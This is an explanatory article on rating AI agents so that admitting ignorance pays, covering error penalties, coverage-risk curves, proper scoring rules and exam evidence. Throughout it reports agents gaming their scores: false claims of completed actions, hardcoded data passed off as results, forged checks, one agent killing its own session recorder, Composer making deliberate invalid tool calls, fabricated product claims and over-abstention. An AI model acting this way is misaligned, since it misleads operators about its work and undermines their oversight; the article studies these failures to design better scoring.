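# Rating AI agents so that admitting ignorance pays: how to score it and how agents game it

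## What an agent rating records and how it changes agents

An agent rating is a score that sums up how an AI agent has handled its past tasks. The agent is a software system, usually a large language model with access to tools such as a browser or a code editor. For each task, it returns an answer, a piece of work, or an admission that it does not know. The operator is the person or organisation that assigns the tasks. In the simplest arrangement, an operator sends tasks to several agents, logs how each one turned out, and uses the log to choose an agent for the next one.

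In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a ledger that records, for each completed task, whether the agent succeeded, how much time and computing power it used, whether it met its deadlines, and how good the operator judged the result to be. They call the resulting public history the agent's reputation and distinguish it from trust, the private threshold an operator sets for a particular job. In their scheme, agents with poor records work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with good records work with little intervention.

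OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests for a language model to one of several competing hosting firms, runs a similar system in production. It rates hosts of the same model, not agents, but the feedback loop is the same. The company rescores the hosts about every five minutes and moves those with abnormally poor records to the back of the queue (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). New hosts stay in a middle tier until they have handled enough traffic to judge.

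### True outcomes and logged outcomes

On a question with one correct answer, an agent can be right, be wrong or abstain, which means declining to answer because it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses this way and argues that counting only right answers when scoring rewards guessing. When the task is to produce a piece of work, an agent can also fail and write a report that hides the failure.

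Hidden failures often involve fabrication, which means presenting something as fact or as finished work without any basis for it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which concerns papers written by AI research agents, uses a narrower definition. It counts a reported number as fabricated only if no experiment produced it, and calls a real number attached to the wrong experiment a misattribution. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, documents how fabrication typically happens. The agent writes plausible simulation code and runs into errors or slow performance. Instead of tracking down the cause, it fills the required data files with hardcoded values or fitted curves in the required format. An operator who checks only that the files exist and have the right columns will log a success.

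Most logs depend on a simple check of this kind. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation lists the faults that count against a host when a model issues a tool call, the structured command through which it operates other software: arguments that do not parse, a missing or unknown tool name, and arguments that do not fit the expected format. A correctly formed command passes even if it cancels the wrong booking. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, explains in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help. It reverses the resolution if the user reopens that conversation, according to the forum post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), but this misses customers who return through another channel, the problem raised in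 the post's title.

The easiest way to check an agent's work is to accept its own report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' reports with outcomes in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, where a program checks whether the final state of a database matches the state the task required. Agents failed 1,730 of them. In 616 of the failures, the agent still claimed in its closing message to have completed an action, such as a refund that was not in the database. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish, asked before proceeding or handed over to a human, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous. An operator who counted those 616 conversations as successes would record a success rate of 88.7% instead of the true 82.5%. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, so the counts are approximate, though human readers agreed with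 the labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field at the end of a task. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so for those two the field gave no information about whether the task had succeeded.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, offers a minimal model of why unchecked reports drift this way. The agent claims success or failure, and the claim must match the outcome if the operator verifies it. If the operator doesn't verify it and claiming success earns any bonus, the agent does best by always claiming success. The model makes the strong assumption that the agent maximises its reward, but many false reports come from ordinary mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged some changes, passed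 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. Tool faults can mislead agents in a similar way. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the most harmful faults returned a plausible fragment of the data, which the agents did not question.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found cases that are harder to excuse. Some agents wrote mock solutions or forged a passing check, and one killed the process recording its own session and still got credit for the task. The term "concealed failure" covers only failures that the agent knows about but does not report, and that the operator does not find. The log records both these and unnoticed honest mistakes as successes, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

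Few operators seem well placed to close the gap. Of the 27 AI product companies that *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed, 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), three quarters of the teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Users can report a wrong answer only if they can tell it is wrong.

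### An invented agent with 1,000 tasks

In an invented example, an agent faces 1,000 tasks of three kinds. The table shows the expected results if it answers all of them.

| Tasks | Probability of being right | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 570 | 30 |
| 250 | 0.6 | 150 | 100 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 15 | 135 |
| 1,000 in all | | 735 | 265 |

Just over half of the wrong answers come from the 150 hardest tasks. If the agent abstained on those, it would give 720 right answers and 130 wrong ones. If it abstained on the 250 tasks of medium difficulty too, it would give 570 right and 30 wrong.

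Coverage is the share of tasks the agent answers instead of abstaining, and it falls from 100% to 85% to 60% across these policies. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) pairs coverage with risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong. Across the same policies, risk falls from 26.5% to 15.3% to 5%. Neither figure is enough alone, since an agent could keep its risk very low by answering only the easiest tasks. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much an abstention is worth compared with a right answer and a wrong one.

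If the operator discovers only 60% of the wrong answers and logs the rest as right, the agent that answers everything has 841 right answers in the log and 159 wrong ones. The agent that abstains on the 150 hardest tasks has 772 right, 78 wrong and 150 abstentions. Attempting those tasks added 15 right answers in reality but 69 in the log. An operator who ranks agents by logged right answers will therefore overrate the agent that guesses, and will overrate it more when they find fewer of the errors.

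### Selection, training and reading

A rating can change how agents behave in three ways. The operator or developer can select the better-rated agents, the developer can train an agent on the score, or the agent can read the scoring rule or its own rating and adapt.

Selection changes which agents get work without changing the agents themselves. Oliva reports that within about two days of OpenRouter switching on its new ordering, errors in tool calls fell by 88% on requests for the model GLM-5 and by 16% on requests for DeepSeek V3.2. The improvement came from sending requests to different hosts. The effect of selection depends on which agents are available. If one of an operator's agents abstains on the 150 hardest tasks and the others guess, a large penalty for errors will direct work to that agent. If they all guess, the penalty may reorder them by skill but won't stop them from guessing.

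Training on ratings changes how an agent behaves, and the agent can learn to exploit flaws in the log that nobody had noticed. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score comes from the responses of real users, and the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative score. Cursor had unintentionally let the model abstain without penalty, and fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making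 risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor had to change the score again to stop the rate of edits from collapsing.

Letting an agent read its rating requires no access to the model's internals, so any operator can try it. Commercial products already allow this. In announcing Frontier, its platform for managing agents inside companies, OpenAI (2026) describes built-in evaluations that show both human managers and the agents what is working. Experiments disagree on whether agents act on such information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to report which parts of an input had influenced their answer. Under one rule, the auditor was more likely to check a part the more important the model called it, so the model gained by reporting nothing. In a one-off choice with the payoffs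 spelled out, the models almost always under-reported under that rule and almost always told the truth when the checks did not depend on the report.

The effect can vanish without explicit payoffs. In 240 runs with two models, Su found that incentive wording in the prompt made no detectable difference to how often agents succeeded, whereas changing the resources allocated to them raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. This is weak evidence about honesty, because success depends on ability, and an agent that already knows it is guessing needs no extra ability to admit it. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2027) tested honesty more directly in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They ran a simulated market in which language-model sellers, which tend to invent product features, saw their own star ratings. When the sellers were told in every round that fabrication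 lowers ratings and low ratings reduce sales, about half of their added claims were still unsupported. A short reminder to watch rating and sales, sent only after a seller's score had dropped, reduced that share to between 6% and 31%, depending on the model. A generic note of the same length, sent at the same moments but with no mention of ratings, changed almost nothing, so the drop came from the reminder's content and not from its timing alone.

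So the same rating can produce different agents, depending on whether it is used for training, selection or prompting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how much the results can differ, using a calculation over five possible outputs, each with a starting probability, a true value and a score. The average true value starts at 0.31. In one version, the score overrates two rare, poor outputs. As pressure to score well increases, a stand-in for training raises the average true value to 0.67, after which it falls to 0.40. Under selection (drawing many outputs and keeping the best-scored), it reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Under a stand-in for prompting, which has limited reach, it ends at 0.60. In a second version, the score overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of what the system produces. The average true value under the stand-in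 for prompting then falls to 0.04, so limited reach does not protect against a flaw in how the score rates outputs that are already common.

The calculation didn't involve a language model, and Wahi's selection picks among the outputs of one system, whereas an operator picks among agents. In both cases, though, more searching makes a rare result more likely to turn up. The rarest of the five outputs has a starting probability of 0.5%, so five draws include it about 2.5% of the time and a thousand draws almost always do. Similarly, an operator choosing among a handful of agents is unlikely to find one with a rare trick for gaming the log, but a developer who trains on millions of logged results is much more likely to produce one.

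A rating that penalises wrong answers could push agents towards three kinds of bad behaviour. An agent may over-abstain, declining tasks it would get right often enough to make answering worthwhile. It may hedge, wording or adjusting its answers so that they score well whether or not they are right. Or it may conceal failures, submitting work it has identified as failed and letting the operator log it as a success.

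## Setting the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A simple scoring rule that allows for abstaining gives an agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. The only number the operator has to choose is L, the error penalty.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the agent's best answer has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is q − L(1 − q). This is above 0, and answering is better than abstaining, when q is above the answering threshold t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. An operator who wants a particular threshold can set L = t/(1 − t).

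C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) that Chow assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities. An agent has only its own estimate of q, but that estimate only has to be on the same side of the threshold t as the true value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where a system that knows its probability is above 0.8 doesn't need to know whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

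### Plain accuracy rewards every guess

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is the case L = 0. The threshold is then 0, so any answer with some chance of being right beats an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader marks abstentions as wrong, because at least one possible answer has a positive probability of being right, whatever the agent believes. Students seem to understand this too, since the response rate in exams without a penalty is usually close to 100%, according to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*.

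Kalai and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. GPT-5-mini would have done slightly better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero, though nobody had told either model about a penalty.

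Few benchmarks apply even a small penalty for wrong answers. Of ten popular evaluations Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An agent that says "I don't know" can therefore score lower than one that makes something up.

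### The 1,000 tasks under different penalties

The invented agent from the previous section faces 600 easy tasks (q = 0.95), 250 medium ones (q = 0.6) and 150 hard ones (q = 0.1). The table shows its expected total score under three policies. Abstaining on every task scores 0 whatever the penalty.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answer all | Answer easy and medium | Answer easy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
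| 0 | 0 | 735 | 720 | 570 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 470 | 590 | 540 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 330 | 480 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1,650 | −450 | 300 |
| 20 | 0.952 | −4,565 | −1,880 | −30 |

At L = 1 the agent does best by answering the easy and medium tasks, which scores 720 − 130 = 590 points at 85% coverage. At L = 3 the medium tasks fall below the threshold. Answering only the easy ones scores 570 − 3 × 30 = 480 points at 60% coverage, while answering everything scores 735 − 3 × 265 = −60. At L = 19 the easy tasks break even, and above that the agent should answer nothing, even though it would get 570 of the easy tasks right.

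The best policy changes only when the penalty L passes 1/9, 1.5 or 19, the values of q/(1 − q) for the three groups. It is the same for any L between 1.5 and 19, so an operator with tasks like these can be quite imprecise about L. A penalty just above 1/9 is enough to make the wildest guesses score worse on average than "I don't know". Real tasks don't fall into such neat groups, so a small change in L will usually change whether the agent should answer a few of them.

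All of this assumes that the operator catches every wrong answer (a missed error goes unpenalized, which lowers the threshold for answering) and that the agent estimates q well. If the agent believed it had a 0.8 chance of being right on the medium tasks, it would answer them at L = 3 and score 330 instead of 480. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. An operator could likewise set a higher penalty for the kinds of task on which an agent is overconfident. Language models do have this problem. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, stated in the prompt, and all four models scored below zero under both rules.

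### The error-coverage curve

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener described its central trade-off as one between coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate). The extremes are answering everything and accepting the errors, and answering only as much as the system can without ever being wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their method gives each prediction a confidence value and rejects those below a cut-off. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the classifier got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it had to label them all. Stricter cut-offs reduced the error rate on the images it did label to 4.9% when it labelled 96% of the set, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%.

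Plotting the error rate at every cut-off gives the error-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the calculation, which works equally well for an agent. The operator has the agent answer every task and state its confidence, sorts the answers from most to least confident, then works down the list, computing the share of wrong answers so far at each step. The average of those shares, called the area under the curve, estimates the error rate at a randomly chosen coverage level.

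The invented agent's three policies are three points on its curve. An operator who saw only the middle one, at 85% coverage, could not tell whether the agent can predict which of its answers will be wrong. Suppose a second agent has an 84.7% chance of being right on each task and cannot predict its errors. If it abstains on 150 tasks at random, it also has 85% coverage and an error rate of 15.3%, and both agents score 330 at L = 3.

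The difference appears when the operator lets each agent choose its best policy. At L = 3 the first agent can answer only the easy tasks and score 480. The second has no easier tasks to choose, so it answers everything and scores 388. At L = 9 the first agent scores 300, while the second has to abstain on everything and scores 0. At L = 1 the second agent wins by 694 to 590 because it knows more. Which agent is preferable depends on how much harm errors do, and one point on the curve is not enough to decide.

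*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates what an agent knows from how well it judges its own answers by comparing its accuracy-coverage curve with the best one possible at the same overall accuracy. A system with overall accuracy a that could spot all its errors would be perfect up to coverage a. Beyond that it would have to include wrong answers, so its accuracy at coverage c would be a/c. For the first agent at 85% coverage, this ceiling is 0.735/0.85, or 86.5%, which is 1.8 points above its actual accuracy. For the second, the ceiling is 99.7%, about 15 points above its actual accuracy.

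Poor self-assessment is only one source of the gap. The first agent ranks the three groups perfectly but still falls 5 points short of the ceiling at 60% coverage, because it can't foresee which 30 of the 600 easy tasks it will get wrong. Rabanser and Papernot treat unpredictable errors and ranking errors as separate components of the gap.

They also find that rescaling a model's confidence has little effect on the gap, because it rarely changes the order of the answers. Lowering an overconfident agent's confidence uniformly can move it to the right point on its curve, but doesn't change the curve. Raising L has the same effect if the agent's ability to rank its answers stays fixed. A better way of measuring confidence can help much more. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the same ImageNet classifier's confidence in two ways. At 60% coverage, one gave an error rate of 10% and the other more than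 20%.

### Paying for abstentions instead of charging for errors

Operators who prefer not to give negative scores can award 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering has an expected score of q and abstaining scores t, so the agent should again answer only when q is above t. Kalai and colleagues show that this is the same rule on a different scale. Subtracting t from each of the three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L.

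With t = 0.75, the invented agent earns 735 points for answering everything and 570 + 0.75 × 400 = 870 for answering only the easy tasks. Subtracting 750 and dividing by 0.25 gives −60 and 480, the scores at L = 3. The two versions rank agents the same way as long as every agent faces the same tasks. But an agent that declines all 1,000 tasks gets 750 points in this version. If the score is a total and the agent can take on extra tasks, it can earn more by declining those too.

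Exam designers found both versions long ago. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the usual penalty for a wrong answer, 1/(n − 1) points on a question with n options, to Holzinger in 1924, and the equivalent credit for a blank, 1/n points, to Lindquist in 1951. With five options, the penalty is 0.25 and the confidence threshold for answering is 0.2, the chance that a random guess is right. These rules only remove the expected gain from random guessing, and an operator who needs reliable answers will often want a much higher threshold.

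Some of the 21 scoring methods in their review combine a credit with a penalty. If an abstention earns *a* points and an error loses *L* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*), so a student who gets 0.7 for a blank and −1 for an error needs 85% confidence to answer. The review also includes a "fair penalty" rule, which gives 0.8 points for a wrong answer to a five-option question and nothing for a blank, so students should always answer.

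People don't always treat equivalent rules alike. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that penalties and abstention credits lead to the same choices only if test-takers are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their expected score and not how much it might vary. The wording matters too. In *Framing effects on risk-taking behavior*, Balart, Ezquerra and Hernandez-Arenaz (2022) told some students that they started with full marks and would lose points for errors and blanks, and gave others the usual description of the same rule. The first group left 12.4% of questions blank and the second 14.9%, with no significant difference in their scores.

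### Choosing the penalty from costs

An operator can derive L from the cost w of a wrong answer and the cost r of referring the task to a human, both in money. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, assumes that declining costs more than a right answer and less than a wrong one. If a right answer costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of (1 − q)w. The agent should answer when that is below r, which means q > 1 − r/w. Setting 1 − r/w equal to L/(1 + L) gives L = w/r − 1. If a referral costs at least as much as an error, the penalty is zero or negative and the agent should always answer.

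Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Suppose a wrong acronym in an internal memo costs $6 in staff time to correct, and asking a colleague costs $4. Then L = 0.5 and the threshold is one third, so of the 1,000 tasks, the agent should refer only the 150 hard ones. The total cost is $1,380 (130 errors at $6 and 150 referrals at $4), compared with $1,590 if the agent answers everything and $1,780 if it answers only the easy tasks.

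For the elevator, suppose a wrong limit costs $5,000 on average and an engineer charges $50 to check it. Then L = 99 and the threshold is 0.99. Even on an easy task, answering has an expected cost of 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, five times the engineer's fee, so the agent should refer everything. If the engineer is also wrong once in 200 cases, each referral has another $25 of expected cost, which lowers L to about 66 and the threshold to 0.985. Overstating a capacity limit is more dangerous than understating it, so instead of using a single penalty, the operator can penalize overestimates more heavily.

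Often there is no credible figure for w. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. They suggest setting a tolerable error rate and then maximizing coverage without exceeding it. On CIFAR-10, their procedure guaranteed an error rate below 2%, with 99.9% confidence, while labelling 85% of the images.

When a rating caps an agent's error rate, easy tasks can offset bad guesses on harder ones. Under a 10% cap, the invented agent can answer all 600 easy tasks and 100 medium ones. It will get 30 of the easy tasks and 40 of the medium ones wrong, and 70 errors in 700 answers is exactly 10%. An agent that can choose its work could take on more easy tasks to make room for more guesses. A fixed penalty per error avoids this problem, because a wrong guess loses the same number of points however many easy tasks the agent answers.

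### What exams with negative marking found

Negative marking, the error penalty used in exams, discourages guessing, but it also leads some people to skip questions they would do better to answer. In an experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, everyone answered every practice question from a US history test when wrong answers lost no points. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the experiment found no difference in knowledge or confidence. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap in skipping between men and women.

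Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2020), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, measured how much more students minded losing money than they enjoyed winning it. The most loss-averse students left more exam questions blank and did worse when wrong answers were penalised. Giving credit for blanks instead doesn't remove the problem. Iriberri and Reybiel, in *Brave Boys and PlayitSafe Girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests in which half the questions gave a point for a blank and nothing for an error. Girls left more of those questions blank than boys did, which lowered their scores.

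Medical schools in the Netherlands provide longer-term evidence. Their old progress test had a question-mark option worth zero points. The test that replaced it adapts its difficulty to the student and has no such option. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) followed 5,914 students through the change. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had used the question mark more often generally did better on the new one, so their old scores had probably understated what they knew. The effect was strongest in the first year and about half as large by the fifth. It also varied between students, and in one of the later years a subgroup showed the reverse.

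Excess caution about answering can do little damage. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, estimated how confident applicants to Turkish universities had to be before they would answer a five-option question with a penalty of 0.25 points for a wrong answer. The break-even point is 20%. In their summary for VoxEU, they put the threshold at about 26% for men of high ability and 27% for women of high ability. Skipping a question at 26% confidence gives up an expected 0.075 points, and the difference between men and women barely changed who ranked highest. In their simulations, raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 improved the selection of able students about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 questions to 70. A Spanish field experiment, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, also found that risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

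These findings apply only partly to agents. An agent that maximises its expected score has no reason to play safe, but the way an operator uses the score can give it one. If the operator drops every agent whose score falls below some mark, an agent just above it can protect its place by abstaining on tasks it should answer. If only the top-rated agent gets work, an agent that is behind has reason to gamble. Akyol and colleagues similarly suggest that the strongest of their applicants fear losing fractions of a point, while weaker ones, whose expected score would not get them in, may even welcome risk. At L = 3, guessing on a hard task loses an agent 2.6 points on average, but an agent one point behind its rival with one hard task left has a 10% chance of drawing level if it guesses and no chance if it abstains.

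## Asking for a probability, and how agents hedge

An operator can decide when to abstain instead of leaving that decision to the agent. The agent answers every task and states the probability c that its answer is right. The operator then uses the answers with c above the threshold t and refers the rest to someone else. On the invented 1,000 tasks, an honest agent would state 0.95 on the easy ones, 0.6 on the medium ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. Whatever the penalty, the operator would then use the same answers that a well-informed agent would have chosen to give under that penalty.

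An agent that states a probability with each answer doesn't need to know the penalty. The same answers can serve one operator who needs 50% confidence and another who needs 99%, and either can change the threshold later without running the agent again. The operator can also compare the stated probabilities with the results. If the agent states 0.8 on the medium tasks and gets 60% of them right, the operator can read its 0.8 as 0.6 from then on.

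Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, the gap is 0.2 on a quarter of the tasks, so the calibration error is 0.05. But calibration alone is a poor target. An agent that states 0.735 on all 1,000 tasks has a calibration error of zero, because it gets 735 of them right, but at L = 3 the operator would use none of its answers.

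### Scores that make the true probability the best report

Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose an agent that states probability c earns 1 − |Y − c|. On a medium task, where the chance of being right is q = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.6 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, or 0.52 on average. Stating 1 earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 0.6 on average. The agent therefore gets the highest average score by stating 1 whenever q is above 0.5.

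A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that score. When the operator applies the previous section's penalty rule to a stated probability, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. At L = 3, an agent that believes its answer has a 0.95 chance of being right expects the same score whether it states 0.8 or 0.99, because the operator uses the answer either way.

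The Brier score is strictly proper. In the version where higher is better, it is 1 − (Y − c)². An agent with probability q of being right expects

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)².

The two sides are equal because both multiply out to 1 − q + 2qc − c². On the right, only the last term contains c, and it is zero when c = q and negative otherwise. So the best report is q, and a report that is off by 0.3 loses 0.09 points on average. On a medium task, the honest report averages 0.76 points and a claim of 0.9 averages 0.67. Over the 1,000 tasks, the honest agent's expected score is 898 points, compared with 805 for the agent that always states 0.735. The Brier score therefore also rewards an agent for knowing which of its answers are doubtful. An agent that needs to finish first, rather than just score well on average, can still gain by stating probabilities that differ from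 what it believes. This matters when operators rank agents.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, because the expected score, q ln c + (1 − q) ln(1 − c), has slope q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = q. The two rules differ mostly near certainty. When an agent is wrong, raising its stated probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers its Brier score from 0.020 to 0.002 and its logarithmic score from −4.6 to −6.9. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that a forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite loss under the logarithmic score, so one such mistake would outweigh any number of good answers.

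Scoring rules also differ in how they weight thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out a theorem by Schervish that practically every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of the losses at all possible thresholds. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the calculation for the Brier score. A wrong answer stated at confidence c passes every threshold t below c, and if it loses 2t at each, the total is c². A right answer stated at c fails every threshold above c, and if it loses 2(1 − t) at each, the total is (1 − c)². The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight it gives 0.5.

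The Brier score is therefore a weak deterrent to overstated confidence where the operator needs near-certainty. In the elevator example, with its threshold of 0.99, an agent that is right 95% of the time but states 0.995 loses only 0.002 Brier points per task. The operator then uses the answer, at an expected cost of $250, instead of paying the engineer's $50 fee. A logarithmic score with a cap on how extreme a report can be is better for such tasks, as is scoring the agent directly at the threshold that matters.

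### How being reliably wrong can pay

An agent chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that is right 30% of the time and says so has an expected score of 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a probability of 0, it scores 1. Wrong answers are easy to find, such as the name of a fruit when the question asks for a year. The invented agent could do this on all 1,000 tasks and raise its score from 898 to 1,000 while doing no useful work. In terms of thresholds, the Brier score penalizes the agent for bad answers that get used and good answers that don't, but not for having no good answer.

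Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a fix that adds α points for every right answer. An honest agent's expected score is then 1 + (α − 1)q + q², whose rate of change with q is α − 1 + 2q. With α = 0, this rate is negative whenever q is below 0.5, so training that improves the score in small steps would make the agent worse at hard tasks. An agent that can switch straight to deliberate errors gains from doing so at any q below 1. With any α above 1, the rate is always positive, so a better answer always raises the expected score. At α = 2, the agent that is right 30% of the time expects 1.39 for an honest attempt and only 1 for a deliberate error.

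A weight of exactly 1 is a borderline case. The honest agent expects a score of 1 + q², which is still more than it would earn by deliberately answering wrong, so an agent that compares the two will try to be right. But the slope of the expected score is zero at q = 0, so an agent that has drifted into always being wrong and saying so gains almost nothing from a small improvement. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight above 1.

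Under the logarithmic score, no fixed weight on correct answers can always make an honest attempt worthwhile, because the score's losses have no limit. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bounded score is needed. An agent with a 5% chance of being right expects a logarithmic score of −0.20 if it tries and reports that chance honestly, but it loses nothing if it deliberately answers wrong and states a probability of 0. A right answer would have to earn about 4 extra points to make trying worthwhile. At a 1% chance it would have to earn about 5.6, and the figure keeps growing as the chance falls.

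Fixing the possible answers in advance also blocks the trick. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 31 models multiple-choice questions, had them distribute probability across all the options, and applied a Brier score to the whole distribution. The correct option doesn't depend on what the model does, so the model can't make the outcome more predictable by choosing badly. This scoring changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary multiple-choice prompt did. Most agent tasks have no short list of possible answers, though, and Damani and colleagues consider it impractical to list and score them all.

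### Training a model on correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues trained models with the borderline weight of 1. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence c. The reward is Y − (Y − c)², so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c².

This reward can be derived from the penalty rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t, where t is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the answer counts only if the stated confidence c is above t. Twice the expected score is then 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues used. A model trained this way must, in effect, state its confidence before learning how large the penalty for an error will be.

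Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. One training set was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The other training set consisted of math problems.

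| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

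The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues say that earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone could lead models to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. The correctness term seems to have prevented that here. On unfamiliar questions the calibration error was still above 0.2, so an operator who bought such a model would have to check its probabilities on their own tasks before setting a threshold.

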